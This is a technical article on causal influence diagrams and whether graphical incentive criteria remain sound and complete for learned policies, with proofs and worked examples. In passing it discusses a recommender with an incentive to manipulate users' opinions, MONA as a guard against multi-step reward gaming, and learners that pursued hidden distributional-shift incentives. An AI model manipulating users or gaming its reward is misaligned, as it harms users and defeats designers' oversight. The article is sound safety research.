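# Whether graphical incentive criteria can be sound and complete when policies are learned

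## Causal influence diagrams and the four incentive criteria

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent facts about the world, an agent's choice, and the payoff the agent seeks, and its arrows run from causes to effects. Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1980s to help people make good choices. AI safety researchers use the arrows in the causal version to work out which variables a machine-learning system could have an incentive to observe, respond to or control. They can do this early, because designers often know which variables affect which others before they know by how much.

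The central theorems come from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which proves a graph test for each of four kinds of incentive. The paper's definitions and proofs assume an optimal policy, meaning the best behaviour available in the decision problem, whereas a trained system follows whatever policy its training produced. How much of the theorems still holds for learned policies is an open question, and the answer depends on exactly what the theorems state.

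### Diagrams, models and policies

The graph is directed and acyclic, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. *Chance nodes* are ordinary variables, *decision nodes* are the agent's choices, and *utility nodes* are the payoffs, whose sum the agent tries to maximize. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows that variable when it chooses, so a decision's parents are its *observations*. The theorems cover diagrams with one decision, written $D$, but that decision can represent a classifier's prediction or the choice of an entire policy in a longer task.

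Two examples run through *Agent Incentives*. In the first, a university uses a model to predict the grades of applicants, and rewards the model for accuracy. The arrows are:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade, and gender → predicted grade
- predicted grade → accuracy

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education. In this hypothetical cohort, gender affects only the predictor's input.

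In the second example an algorithm chooses which posts to show a user, and its utility is clicks:

- original opinions → model of original opinions → posts to show
- original opinions → influenced opinions, and posts to show → influenced opinions
- posts to show → clicks, and influenced opinions → clicks

The designers want the algorithm to show posts that suit the user, without manipulating the user's opinions to make clicks easier to get.

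A diagram leaves out all the numbers. A *model* of the diagram supplies them: a finite set of values for each variable, and a function that computes each chance or utility node from its parents and a private noise term,

$$V = f^V(\mathrm{Pa}^V, \mathcal{E}^V),$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}^V$ are the parents of $V$ and the noise terms $\mathcal{E}^V$ are independent of one another. (The literature's full name for this object is "structural causal influence model".) All the randomness sits in the noise, so once somebody fixes the complete list of noise values $\varepsilon$, every variable has a definite value. Only the decision lacks a function. The agent supplies it, and that function is the *policy* $\pi$, which takes the observations, plus some noise if the agent wants to randomise, and returns a decision. A model and a policy together give an expected utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, where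 $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the utility nodes. An optimal policy makes this as large as possible.

An *intervention* $do(X=x)$ replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. We write $D_x$ for the decision that results from this intervention. Intervening on an applicant's high school changes the education, the grade and the predictor's input, but not race, because influence runs only along the arrows. A *soft* intervention replaces $f^X$ with another function $g^X$ of the same parents and noise.

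Value of information, the oldest of the four incentives, needs only the probabilities, but the other three need correct causal arrows. Shachter illustrates the difference in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* with a petrol tank and its gauge. The graphs "tank → gauge" and "gauge → tank" fit the same observational data equally well, but forcing the needle to "full" puts no petrol in the tank, and only the first graph represents this correctly.

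### d-separation and the minimal reduction

An observation is useful to an agent if it gives information about the payoff that the agent does not already have. *d-separation* is the rule for checking this on a graph. It depends on three patterns, which Shachter illustrates with everyday examples.

In a *chain*, such as stock value yesterday → stock value today → stock value tomorrow, the first variable is evidence about the last until the middle one is observed. Someone who knows today's value learns nothing more about tomorrow's from yesterday's. In a *fork*, two variables share a cause, and observing that cause also makes them independent. If a possibly bent coin is spun twice, the first result is evidence about the second because both depend on the coin's bias, but it is useless to someone who already knows the bias. In a *collider*, two variables share an effect, and observing that effect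 makes them dependent. A cold and a cat allergy both cause sneezing, and neither is evidence about the other until the sneezing is observed. If a guest is sneezing, scratches on the host's furniture suggest that there is a cat, which makes an allergy more likely and a cold less likely.

A set $Z$ of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in $Z$, or a collider whose middle node and descendants are all outside $Z$. The arrows along a path can point in either direction. If $Z$ blocks every path between $X$ and $Y$, they are d-separated given $Z$, written $X \perp Y \mid Z$; otherwise they are d-connected.

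Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, recall from earlier work on Bayesian networks that d-separated variables are independent in every model of the graph, while d-connected variables are only guaranteed to be dependent in at least one. Shachter gives an example in which d-connected variables are independent. Two fair coins are flipped, and the player wins a prize if they match. Both coins have an arrow to the prize, but seeing only one of them doesn't change the probability that the player has won.

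Now take an observation $X$ and let $\mathbf{U}^D$ be the utility nodes downstream of the decision. The observation is *requisite* if it is d-connected to downstream utility given the decision and all the other observations,

$$X \not\perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\},$$

and nonrequisite otherwise. In the grade diagram high school is requisite, because the path high school → education → grade → accuracy contains nothing that the conditioning set blocks. Gender takes slightly more work. The path gender → predicted grade → accuracy is a chain through the decision, which is in the conditioning set, so it is shut. There is also a path gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy. Predicted grade is a collider on it, and conditioning on the decision opens that collider; but the path then runs through high school as the middle of a fork,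 and high school is a known observation. Both paths are shut and gender is nonrequisite.

Deleting the arrows from all nonrequisite observations into the decision yields the *minimal reduction* of the diagram. Here, this removes only the arrow from gender to predicted grade. It removes no arrows from the content diagram, because the model of original opinions is connected to clicks through the fork at original opinions and is therefore requisite.

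Everitt and colleagues justify the deletion with a lemma, proved along lines due to Lauritzen and Nilsson, that every model has at least one optimal policy that ignores the nonrequisite observations. Other optimal policies may well use them. For example, if two predictions are equally good for a given school, a predictor that chooses between them by the applicant's gender loses no accuracy and is still optimal.

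### Value of information and response incentives

Write $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$ for the highest expected utility that any policy attains in the model $\mathcal{M}$. The *value of information* of $X$ is the gain from letting the agent see $X$ before it decides,

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X\to D}) - \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X\not\to D}),$$

where the first model has the arrow $X \to D$ and the second lacks it. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, illustrate it with a coin flip. The agent earns 1 for calling the flip correctly and 0 otherwise. Seeing the coin first guarantees 1, guessing blind earns 0.5 on average, and the value of information is 0.5. The definition excludes descendants of the decision, since an arrow from one of them back to $D$ would close a loop.

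The graph test (Theorem 9 of *Agent Incentives*) is to add the arrow $X \to D$ if it is missing and check whether $X$ is then a requisite observation. In the grade diagram, high school passes and gender fails. Race also fails, because it gives no information about the grade beyond what the applicant's school gives. Education passes although the predictor never observes it. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues suggests two practical readings of such a result for an unobserved variable. The agent may infer the variable from what it does observe, or, where the diagram only approximates reality, it may find a way to observe it directly, as a poker player might peek at an opponent's cards.

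A *response incentive* concerns what moves the decision. A policy responds to $X$ if, for some value $x$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise,

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

The variable $X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The word "every" excludes responses that the task doesn't require, such as using gender to break ties like the one above. The policy stays fixed while $X$ changes. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, call such changes post-policy interventions, meaning that the agent has no chance to adapt its policy to them.

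The test (Theorem 12) is whether the minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to $D$. It contains one from race, through high school, but the reduction removes the path from gender that was in the original diagram. The predictor can therefore have an incentive to treat applicants differently by race even though learning their race would not improve its performance. In any given model, a sensitive attribute has a response incentive if and only if every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to it. This roughly means that changing the attribute, and whatever follows from it, would change the decision.

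Removing high school from the predictor's inputs eliminates the response incentive on race. In some models, it also gives race a positive value of information, because no remaining input provides the same information. A designer who later adds a correlate of race to the inputs should expect the predictor to use it.

### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

A variable has positive *value of control* if the agent could do better by also choosing how that variable behaves:

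$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{g^X}) > \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}) \quad \text{for at least one soft intervention } g^X,$$

where $\mathcal{M}_{g^X}$ is the model $\mathcal{M}$ with $g^X$ in place of $f^X$. The agent chooses a function here, and a constant would sometimes be useless. Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, describe a firm that sets its inventory after reading a demand forecast. Fixing the forecast at "highest demand" does nothing for profit, because it tells the firm nothing about real demand. Making the forecast track demand more closely does help, and that means changing the function that produces it.

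By Theorem 16, a diagram allows positive value of control for a non-decision node $X$ exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. Every non-decision node in the content diagram meets this condition, including original opinions, as does every non-decision node in the grade diagram except gender. For example, a predictor that could set the grades would give everyone the same grade and so always predict correctly.

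Nothing in this definition asks whether the agent *can* influence the variable. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, complained that on such a definition a chess program always has an incentive to control its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no means of bringing it about. Their remedy, which *Agent Incentives* adopts under the name *instrumental control incentive*, routes the decision's influence through $X$ alone. Let the agent follow its policy, but let $X$ take the value it would have had under some alternative decision $d$. The resulting utility is the nested counterfactual $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there are observations $\mathrm{pa}^D$ of positive probability and an alternative decision $d$ with

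$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

The quantifiers follow Carey and colleagues. The 2021 version fixes one set of observations for all optimal policies and leaves the choice of $d$ implicit, but the graph test is the same for both versions.

That test (Theorem 18) is whether the diagram has a directed path from $D$ to a utility node through $X$. It uses the original diagram, which doesn't need to be reduced first. For the recommender, influenced opinions lie on such a path but original opinions do not, although both have value of control. Everitt and colleagues propose a redesign that rewards the algorithm for *predicted* clicks, computed from a separately trained model of the user's preferences. This removes the path through influenced opinions and therefore the incentive, provided that the click model predicts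 the behaviour of the user as they originally were.

*MONA* (2025) applies this theorem to a training method meant to stop reinforcement learners from gaming their reward over several steps. The paper shows that a MONA agent choosing an action has a control incentive only on the state and rewards that directly follow, while an ordinary reinforcement learner also has a control incentive on all later states and rewards.

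The table below shows the results of the four tests for both diagrams. "Yes" means the diagram allows the incentive, and a dash means the definition does not cover the variable.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gender | no | no | no | no |
| High school | yes | yes | yes | no |
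| Education | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grade | yes | no | yes | no |
| Accuracy | – | – | yes | yes |
| Original opinions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Model of original opinions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Influenced opinions | – | no | yes | yes |
| Clicks | – | – | yes | yes |

### Soundness and completeness

A "no" in the table is a much stronger statement than a "yes". A graph test is *sound* if a "no" rules the incentive out in every model of the diagram. It is *complete* if, whenever the answer is "yes", at least one model of the diagram has the incentive. With both properties,

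$$\text{the test on } (\mathcal{G}, X) \text{ gives yes} \iff \text{some model of } \mathcal{G} \text{ has the incentive on } X.$$

All four tests are sound and complete in this sense.

The model used to prove completeness can be very artificial. For example, a simple model shows that the content diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions. Every variable is 0 or 1, influenced opinions copy the decision, clicks copy influenced opinions, and everything else is 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If influenced opinions instead took the value they would have under decision 0, utility would be 0, so the incentive exists in this model. Completeness requires only one such model, which need not resemble any real recommender.

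So even when a test is right about a diagram, a "yes" settles nothing about the designer's particular model. In a made-up family of models for the grade diagram, half the applicants come from each of two high schools, and grades are either high or low. A grade is high with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$ at the first school and low with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$ at the second, where $\delta$ lies between 0 and $\tfrac12$. The predictor earns 1 for a correct prediction. If it sees the school, it is right with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$. If it doesn't, it can do no better than $\tfrac12$, because half of all grades are high. The value of information of high school is therefore $\delta$. These models all share one graph, so the test returns "yes" for every one of them, but the value ranges from $\tfrac12$ down to 0, which it reaches when the school makes no difference to grades.

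Completeness means that no other test on the same graph could do better, because the whole family shares that graph. A sharper answer requires information about the functions and probabilities. A designer who removes a path to remove an incentive relies on soundness, which holds regardless of those details. But if the diagram omits an influence that exists in the real system, a finding of no incentive may not hold for that system.

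### Where the criteria came from

Ronald Howard introduced the value of information in 1966. Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) gave an algorithm for computing optimal policies directly on the diagram. Everitt and colleagues also credit that paper with the concept of value of control and the first graphical condition on it, which requires a variable with positive value of control to be an ancestor of a utility node. This condition is sound but incomplete. In the grade diagram, gender is an ancestor of accuracy through the predicted grade, so Shachter's condition cannot rule out positive value of control for gender. Theorem 16 can rule it out because it requires a path that remains after the useless arrow is removed.

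For value of information, soundness was proved first, by Fagiuoli and Zaffalon in 1998 and by Lauritzen and Nilsson in 2001. Completeness was harder, partly because d-connection alone is too weak a condition. An observation that shifts the payoff by the same amount whatever the agent does is informative about utility but useless for choosing an action. Nielsen and Jensen attempted a completeness proof in 1999, but their criterion conditioned on all the observations, including the one being tested. Read literally, it therefore excluded even high school in the grade example. Everitt and colleagues describe their proof as the first correct one. Two other groups found the result independently in 2020.

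With several decisions, Carey and colleagues report that a complete criterion for value of information exists only if later decisions have access to the important information from earlier ones. Without that condition, they proved part of what completeness would require and left the rest open.

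## Defining incentives by what a learner does

All four definitions rely on optimal policies, which training may not reach. An obvious repair is to keep the formulas but apply them to the policies that training produces. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) lists the choice of learning algorithm as a force on behaviour separate from incentives, whereas this repair makes that choice part of the incentive.

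*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the nearest published definition. It calls an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* by a learner if the learner actually behaves that way. Nobody seems to have restated the four graphical incentives along these lines, so the definitions and derivations below are new except where a source is cited.

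### Learning rules and limit sets

A *learning rule* $L$ takes a model $\mathcal{M}$ and a starting policy $\pi_0$ and returns a *trajectory*, which is a sequence of policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$, one per update. When an algorithm samples data at random, as most do, the random seed is also an input to $L$.

A simple rule for the grade predictor will serve as an example. The predictor sees an applicant's school and gender, and for each combination it has a probability of predicting "high" and a probability of predicting "low". Each update multiplies every prediction's probability by its expected payoff and rescales the two to add up to one. In the family of models from the previous section, the better prediction for a school is right with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac12-\delta$. Every update therefore multiplies the odds on the better prediction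 by

$$\frac{\tfrac12+\delta}{\tfrac12-\delta},$$

which is 3 when $\delta=\tfrac14$.

The *limit set* contains the policies that the trajectory approaches again and again:

$$\Omega(\mathcal{M},\pi_0)=\{\pi : \pi_{t_k}\to\pi \text{ for some times } t_1<t_2<\cdots\}.$$

The limit set $\Omega$ is never empty, because with finitely many observations and decisions the policies form a closed and bounded set. It contains a single policy if training converges, and many if the learning rule cycles forever. *Limit-set semantics* defines incentives by the policies in $\Omega$, and *trajectory semantics* defines them by the policies $\pi_t$ at finite times.

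The two can disagree throughout training. Let $\delta=\tfrac14$, and suppose that for the first school the predictor starts with even odds on "high" for men and two-to-one odds for women. The probability of "high" is 0.75 for men and 0.86 for women after one update, and 0.996 and 0.998 after five. The predictor treats men and women differently at every finite time, but its limit policy treats them alike. A deployed system has had finitely many updates, so trajectory semantics describes it more literally. The limit set is an idealisation, closer to Krueger and colleagues' "revealed" than to their "pursued".

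The learning rule above produces probabilities, but the definition of a response incentive compares $D_x(\varepsilon)$ with $D(\varepsilon)$ for a fixed setting of the noise. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) points out that many different functions of the noise give the same probabilities, and that counterfactuals can depend on which function is chosen. The paper draws independent noise for each set of observations, so a predictor that tosses a fair coin for everyone "responds" to gender, because a man and a woman get separate tosses. A better convention here is to use a single random number between 0 and 1 for all observations and convert it into a decision in a fixed order. A policy then responds to $X$ exactly when some intervention on $X$ can lead to observations for which its probabilities are different.

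### The four incentives restated

The value concepts need a number for how well training does. Let

$$\mathcal{V}_L(\mathcal{M},\pi_0)=\max_{\pi\in\Omega(\mathcal{M},\pi_0)}\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$$

be the *trained utility*, the expected utility of the best limit policy. A cautious designer might prefer the worst one, and the two agree whenever training converges. In the table, "influence through $X$ matters" under a policy $\pi$ means that $\pi$ satisfies the inequality in the definition of an instrumental control incentive, for some observations of positive probability and some alternative decision.

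| Incentive on $X$ | Optimal policies | Limit-set semantics | Trajectory semantics at time $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | every optimal policy responds to $X$ | every policy in $\Omega$ responds to $X$ | $\pi_t$ responds to $X$ |
| Instrumental control | influence through $X$ matters under every optimal policy | influence through $X$ matters under every policy in $\Omega$ | influence through $X$ matters under $\pi_t$ |
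| Value of information | $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X\to D})-\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X\not\to D})$ | the same difference with $\mathcal{V}_L$ for $\mathcal{V}^*$ | difference in expected utility between the two training runs after $t$ updates |
| Value of control | $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{g^X})>\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$ for some $g^X$ | the same inequality with $\mathcal{V}_L$ for $\mathcal{V}^*$ | for some $g^X$, the run in $\mathcal{M}_{g^X}$ is ahead after $t$ updates |

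The last two rows compare two training runs, and each run needs a starting policy. For value of information, the simplest choice is to start both runs from the same policy, one that ignores $X$.

A claim about the whole of training must also specify whether it holds at every $t$, at some $t$, or at every $t$ after a certain point. In an example from *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), an agent sets the two digits of a combination lock, one after the other, and earns 1 if both are 9. If the first digit is 9, the second decision has an instrumental control incentive on the stored second digit. If the first digit is 8, no second digit can open the lock, so the incentive is absent. For a learner that begins by always choosing 8 first, the incentive therefore appears only after training changes the first choice to 9.

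### Which policies, starts and learners count

The restated response incentive requires *every* limit policy to respond to $X$. Requiring only *some* limit policy to respond would make incentives more common, which would make soundness harder to prove and completeness easier. The "some" reading is often more useful for ruling out harm. If training keeps alternating between a fair predictor and an unfair one, there is no incentive to be unfair under the "every" reading, even though applicants may still face the unfair predictor. Hammond and colleagues meet the same problem in games with several equilibria. They return one answer for each equilibrium and allow further questions about all of the answers, some of them, or the largest value among them. They also mention putting a probability distribution over policies, which for a learner could come from random starting policies.

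The starting policy can matter just as much. With $\delta=\tfrac14$, the multiplication rule reaches the best predictor from any start that gives both predictions a nonzero probability in every case. But a predictor that starts out certain that every applicant will get a high grade stays certain, since multiplying a zero probability leaves it at zero. This predictor never responds to the school, although every optimal predictor does. High school therefore has a response incentive from *almost every* start, meaning that the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of policies. This is probably the right standard for a system with random initial weights. But a developer who fine-tunes an existing model starts from a particular policy, which may be one of the exceptions.

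A result for one learning rule may also fail for another, even if the task is the same. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with a learner that predicts two random numbers, both with mean zero, and is scored by squared error. If its guess for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number has no variance at the next step. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss at the current step. Guessing just above 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to that loss but removes the first number's variance from the next step's loss, so it lowers the total expected loss over the two steps whenever that variance exceeds 0.25.

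Ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It ranked them by their loss on the last step of each interval, which favoured those whose earlier guesses had made the first number easy to predict. This could produce high rates of the unwanted behaviour, although the loss function had not changed. In a second test, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes pursued long-term gains even when the researchers had set it to maximise only the current reward.

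A theorem should specify the class of learning rules it covers. Soundness for a class means that when the graph test is negative, the incentive is absent for every rule in the class, so each added rule makes soundness harder to satisfy. Completeness for a class could mean that when the test is positive, each rule has some model in which the incentive appears. A stronger version would require a single model in which the incentive appears for all the rules.

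### Frozen and retrained interventions

Besides post-policy interventions, Hammond and colleagues consider *pre-policy* ones, which agents know about when they choose their policies. In their example, a worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. An automated hiring system observes only whether the worker has a degree. If the worker is forced to attend without the system's knowledge, the worker's expected payoff is between −1.5 and 3.5, depending on which equilibrium they were in. If the system can choose its policy again knowing that everyone attends, a degree carries no information about the worker. With the same payoffs, the system's best policy is then to hire every graduate, and the worker's expected payoff is exactly 3.5.

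A *frozen* intervention changes a variable while the policy stays fixed, and is the counterpart for a learner of a post-policy intervention. A *retrained* intervention changes the variable and then runs the learning rule again. Response incentives use frozen interventions, since $D_x$ and $D$ come from the same policy. Value of information and value of control involve retraining, since each compares the results of two separate optimisations. Everitt, Fox and colleagues group instrumental control incentives with the value concepts, as hypothetical changes to the environment to which policies might adapt. But the formal definition uses the same policy on both sides of the inequality, so this incentive also uses frozen interventions.

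In the fairness example, no frozen intervention on race can change the prediction once the university removes high school from the predictor's inputs. But suppose race determines school, and two thirds of applicants come from the second school, where low grades are more common. A good predictor without access to the school predicts "low" for everyone. If an intervention on race sends every applicant to the first school and the university retrains the predictor, it will predict "high" for everyone. Race then affects the prediction through the training data, a route that the diagram doesn't include.

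Retraining also requires choosing a policy to start from. Pre-policy interventions in games don't require this choice, because Hammond and colleagues recompute the equilibria of the changed game from scratch. Under the multiplication rule, a predictor that resumes from the exact limit policy "always low" can never switch to "high", but one that restarts from even odds will.

Some systems contain several learned parts, and an engineer may retrain only one of them. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the pre-policy and post-policy distinction to interventions that only some agents can see. The same idea would cover an engineer who retrains a recommender after its users change but leaves the separately trained click model as it was.

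### What carries over by inclusion

Write $\Pi^*(\mathcal{M})$ for the set of optimal policies, and let $\varphi(\pi)$ stand for either "$\pi$ responds to $X$" or "influence through $X$ matters under $\pi$". The incentive in the old sense means that $\varphi$ holds for every policy in $\Pi^*(\mathcal{M})$. In the limit-set sense it means that $\varphi$ holds for every policy in $\Omega(\mathcal{M},\pi_0)$. If every limit policy is optimal, then

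$$\Omega(\mathcal{M},\pi_0)\subseteq\Pi^*(\mathcal{M}),$$

and whatever holds throughout the larger set holds throughout the smaller one. An incentive in the old sense is then an incentive in the new sense.

Completeness follows for both incentives. When the graph test gives "yes", the proofs by Everitt and colleagues construct a model that has the old incentive. If all the limit policies in that model are optimal, the model also has the new incentive. The learning rule only needs to succeed in these constructed models, one for each diagram and variable, but the models may not be easy to learn.

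Carey proves a similar chain of implications for problems with several decisions, again by inclusion. An incentive that holds for all policies also holds for all optimal policies, so it holds for at least one optimal policy and therefore for at least one policy. The argument here adds the limit set to the chain, which is valid only if training ends in optimal policies.

Inclusion doesn't help with soundness, because a smaller set of policies can have an incentive that the larger set lacks. If $\delta=0$ in the grade predictor example, school makes no difference to grades, so every predictor is right half the time and is optimal. The multiplication rule then multiplies all odds by 1, so the policy never changes. Almost every starting policy treats men and women at least slightly differently, and it will continue to do so. Gender therefore has a response incentive in the limit-set sense, although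 the graph test gives "no".

Soundness of the response criterion does carry over if the limit set contains an optimal policy $\tilde\pi$ that ignores the nonrequisite observations. The steps are:

1. Suppose the test gives "no", so that the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to $D$.
2. Then $X$ is not a requisite observation, and no requisite observation is a descendant of $X$. Otherwise there would be such a path.
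3. An intervention on $X$ changes only $X$ and its descendants, so it leaves every requisite observation as it was.
4. Under $\tilde\pi$ the decision depends only on those observations and the noise, so $D_x(\varepsilon)=D(\varepsilon)$ for every $x$ and $\varepsilon$.
5. At least one limit policy therefore doesn't respond to $X$, and $X$ has no response incentive.

The argument does not require $\tilde\pi$ to be optimal, so it works for any limit policy that ignores the nonrequisite observations. For the original theorem, Everitt and colleagues construct a policy that ignores these observations by taking any optimal policy, picking one possible value of the observations, and having the agent act as if it always saw that value. The altered policy is still optimal, so it belongs to $\Pi^*(\mathcal{M})$. But a learning rule may never make this substitution, and the altered policy need not belong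 to $\Omega$. The condition is stricter still under the "some" reading, because a single limit policy that uses gender would create an incentive.

The instrumental control criterion does not need this condition, because Everitt and colleagues' soundness proof starts from an arbitrary policy and therefore covers any policy a learner has.

### Learned value can be negative

For the two value concepts, it doesn't matter *which* optimal policy training reaches, because all optimal policies have the same expected utility. What matters is how far training falls short of the optimum. Let

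$$s(\mathcal{M})=\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})-\mathcal{V}_L(\mathcal{M},\pi_0)\geq 0$$

be this shortfall. Substituting it into the definition of learned value of information gives

$$\text{learned value}=\text{optimal value}+s(\mathcal{M}_{X\not\to D})-s(\mathcal{M}_{X\to D}).$$

If training reaches an optimal policy in both models, both shortfalls are zero and the learned value equals the old one, so soundness and completeness carry over.

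Soundness and completeness each require less on their own. When the graph test gives "no", the optimal value is zero, and the learned value cannot be positive if training is optimal *without* $X$. When the test gives "yes", some model has a positive optimal value, and the learned value in that model is also positive if the shortfall *with* $X$ is smaller than the optimal value. For value of control, soundness similarly requires optimal training in the original model, and completeness requires good enough training in a model where an intervention $g^X$ helps.

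The old value of information can never be negative. An agent that sees $X$ can always ignore it, so every policy available without $X$ is also available with it. A learner may fail to ignore $X$. Suppose 80% of all applicants get high grades, whichever of three regions they come from, and a predictor learns from three past records, one from each region. If it doesn't see the region, it predicts the majority grade among the three records. That is "high" with probability 0.896, so on average it is right with probability

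$$0.896\times0.8+0.104\times0.2=0.7376.$$

If the learner sees the region, it copies the grade of the one record from the applicant's region and is right with probability $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. An optimal policy is right with probability 0.8 whether or not it sees the region. The learned value of information of region is therefore −0.0576, while its optimal value is zero.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that extra information can also lower an agent's expected utility when other agents are involved, for example because an adversary who knows the agent has it becomes more cautious. The loss here comes entirely from dividing a small amount of data into three parts, and involves no other agent.

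In the same example, region has a positive learned value of control. An intervention that gives every applicant the same region lets the learner use all three records together, which raises its accuracy from 0.68 to 0.7376. The original theorem rules out any value of control for region because region has no directed path to accuracy in the minimal reduction.

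## Soundness in the limit of training

Everitt and colleagues prove soundness separately for each of the four tests. The proof for instrumental control does not assume optimal behaviour. The other three proofs use that assumption mainly through a single lemma, so whether those tests remain sound for a trained policy depends largely on whether the lemma still holds for it.

### The lemma behind three of the proofs

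*Agent Incentives* proves in Lemma 25 that every model has an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. A *decision context* is everything the agent sees, written as a pair $(r,n)$, where $r$ is the values of the requisite observations and $n$ is the values of the nonrequisite ones.

The proof begins with the graph. By definition, each nonrequisite observation is d-separated from downstream utility given the decision and all the other observations. The proof merges these facts into one: the nonrequisite observations *together* are d-separated from downstream utility given the decision and the requisite observations alone. This merging is valid for d-separation but not for probabilities in general. If two inputs are exact copies, either one is useless to somebody who has the other, even if the pair is very informative. (A graph in which both copies come from a relevant common cause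 marks both as requisite, so the proof is safe.)

It follows that once the agent knows $r$, the value of $n$ makes no difference to how good a decision is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_d \mid r,n]=\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_d \mid r,n']\quad\text{for every decision } d,$$

provided that both contexts have positive probability. Here $\mathcal{U}$ counts only the utility downstream of the decision, since no policy affects the rest.

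Now apply the construction from the previous section, which turns any optimal policy $\pi^*$ into one that treats every $n$ as a fixed value $\tilde n$:

$$\tilde\pi(r,n,\varepsilon^D)=\pi^*(r,\tilde n,\varepsilon^D).$$

The new policy is optimal because

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[\mathcal{U}\mid r,n]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}\mid r,\tilde n]=\max_d\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_d\mid r,\tilde n]=\max_d\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_d\mid r,n]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}\mid r,n].$$

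The first and third equalities follow from d-separation and hold for any policy. The second and fourth hold only because $\pi^*$ chooses a best decision in both contexts.

The published proof has a small gap at this point. It requires $\tilde n$ to have positive probability, but its chain of equalities holds only if $\tilde n$ can occur *together with* each $r$. Suppose the grade diagram also has an arrow from gender to high school, and the first school admits only boys and the second only girls. Gender is still nonrequisite. If $\tilde n$ is "male", then $\tilde\pi$ treats each girl from the second school as a boy from that school. No such applicant exists, so an optimal policy may do anything in that context, including predicting "high" where "low" is the better guess. With $\delta=\tfrac14$, the supposedly optimal $\tilde\pi$ could then be right half the time, while the best policy is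 right three quarters of the time.

The construction can be repaired by picking a separate $\tilde n$ for each $r$ that can occur together with it. The policy still depends only on $r$, the equalities hold, and the lemma is true as stated. Carey's thesis repeats the original construction unchanged. The gap does not affect the theorems, but it arises because optimal policies can act arbitrarily in contexts that never occur, and this freedom matters much more for learned policies.

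### Where each proof uses optimality

Suppose $X$ fails the test for value of information. Then $X$ is nonrequisite in the diagram with the arrow $X\to D$. By the lemma, some policy $\tilde\pi$ ignores $X$ but is optimal even among policies that can use it. An agent without access to $X$ can follow the same policy and do just as well, so the value of information is zero. The argument uses optimality in the lemma and again in the last step, which assumes that an agent without $X$ would find a policy as good as $\tilde\pi$.

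The response proof uses optimality only through the lemma, which guarantees one optimal policy that does not respond to $X$. The proof does not limit how much other optimal policies respond to $X$.

The value of control proof is a chain. Let $g^X$ be any soft intervention, let $\pi$ be an optimal policy in the changed model $\mathcal{M}_{g^X}$, and let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy that the lemma supplies for that same changed model. Write $\mathcal{M}^{\min}$ for a model with the useless arrows removed. Then

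$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \text{ in } \mathcal{M}_{g^X}
&=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \text{ in } \mathcal{M}_{g^X} && \text{(Lemma 25)}\\
&=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \text{ in } \mathcal{M}^{\min}_{g^X} && (\tilde\pi \text{ ignores the removed arrows})\\
&=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \text{ in } \mathcal{M}^{\min} && (X \text{ has no path to utility})\\
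&=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \text{ in } \mathcal{M} && (\tilde\pi \text{ is also available here})\\
&\le \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}) && \text{(the best policy is at least as good)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

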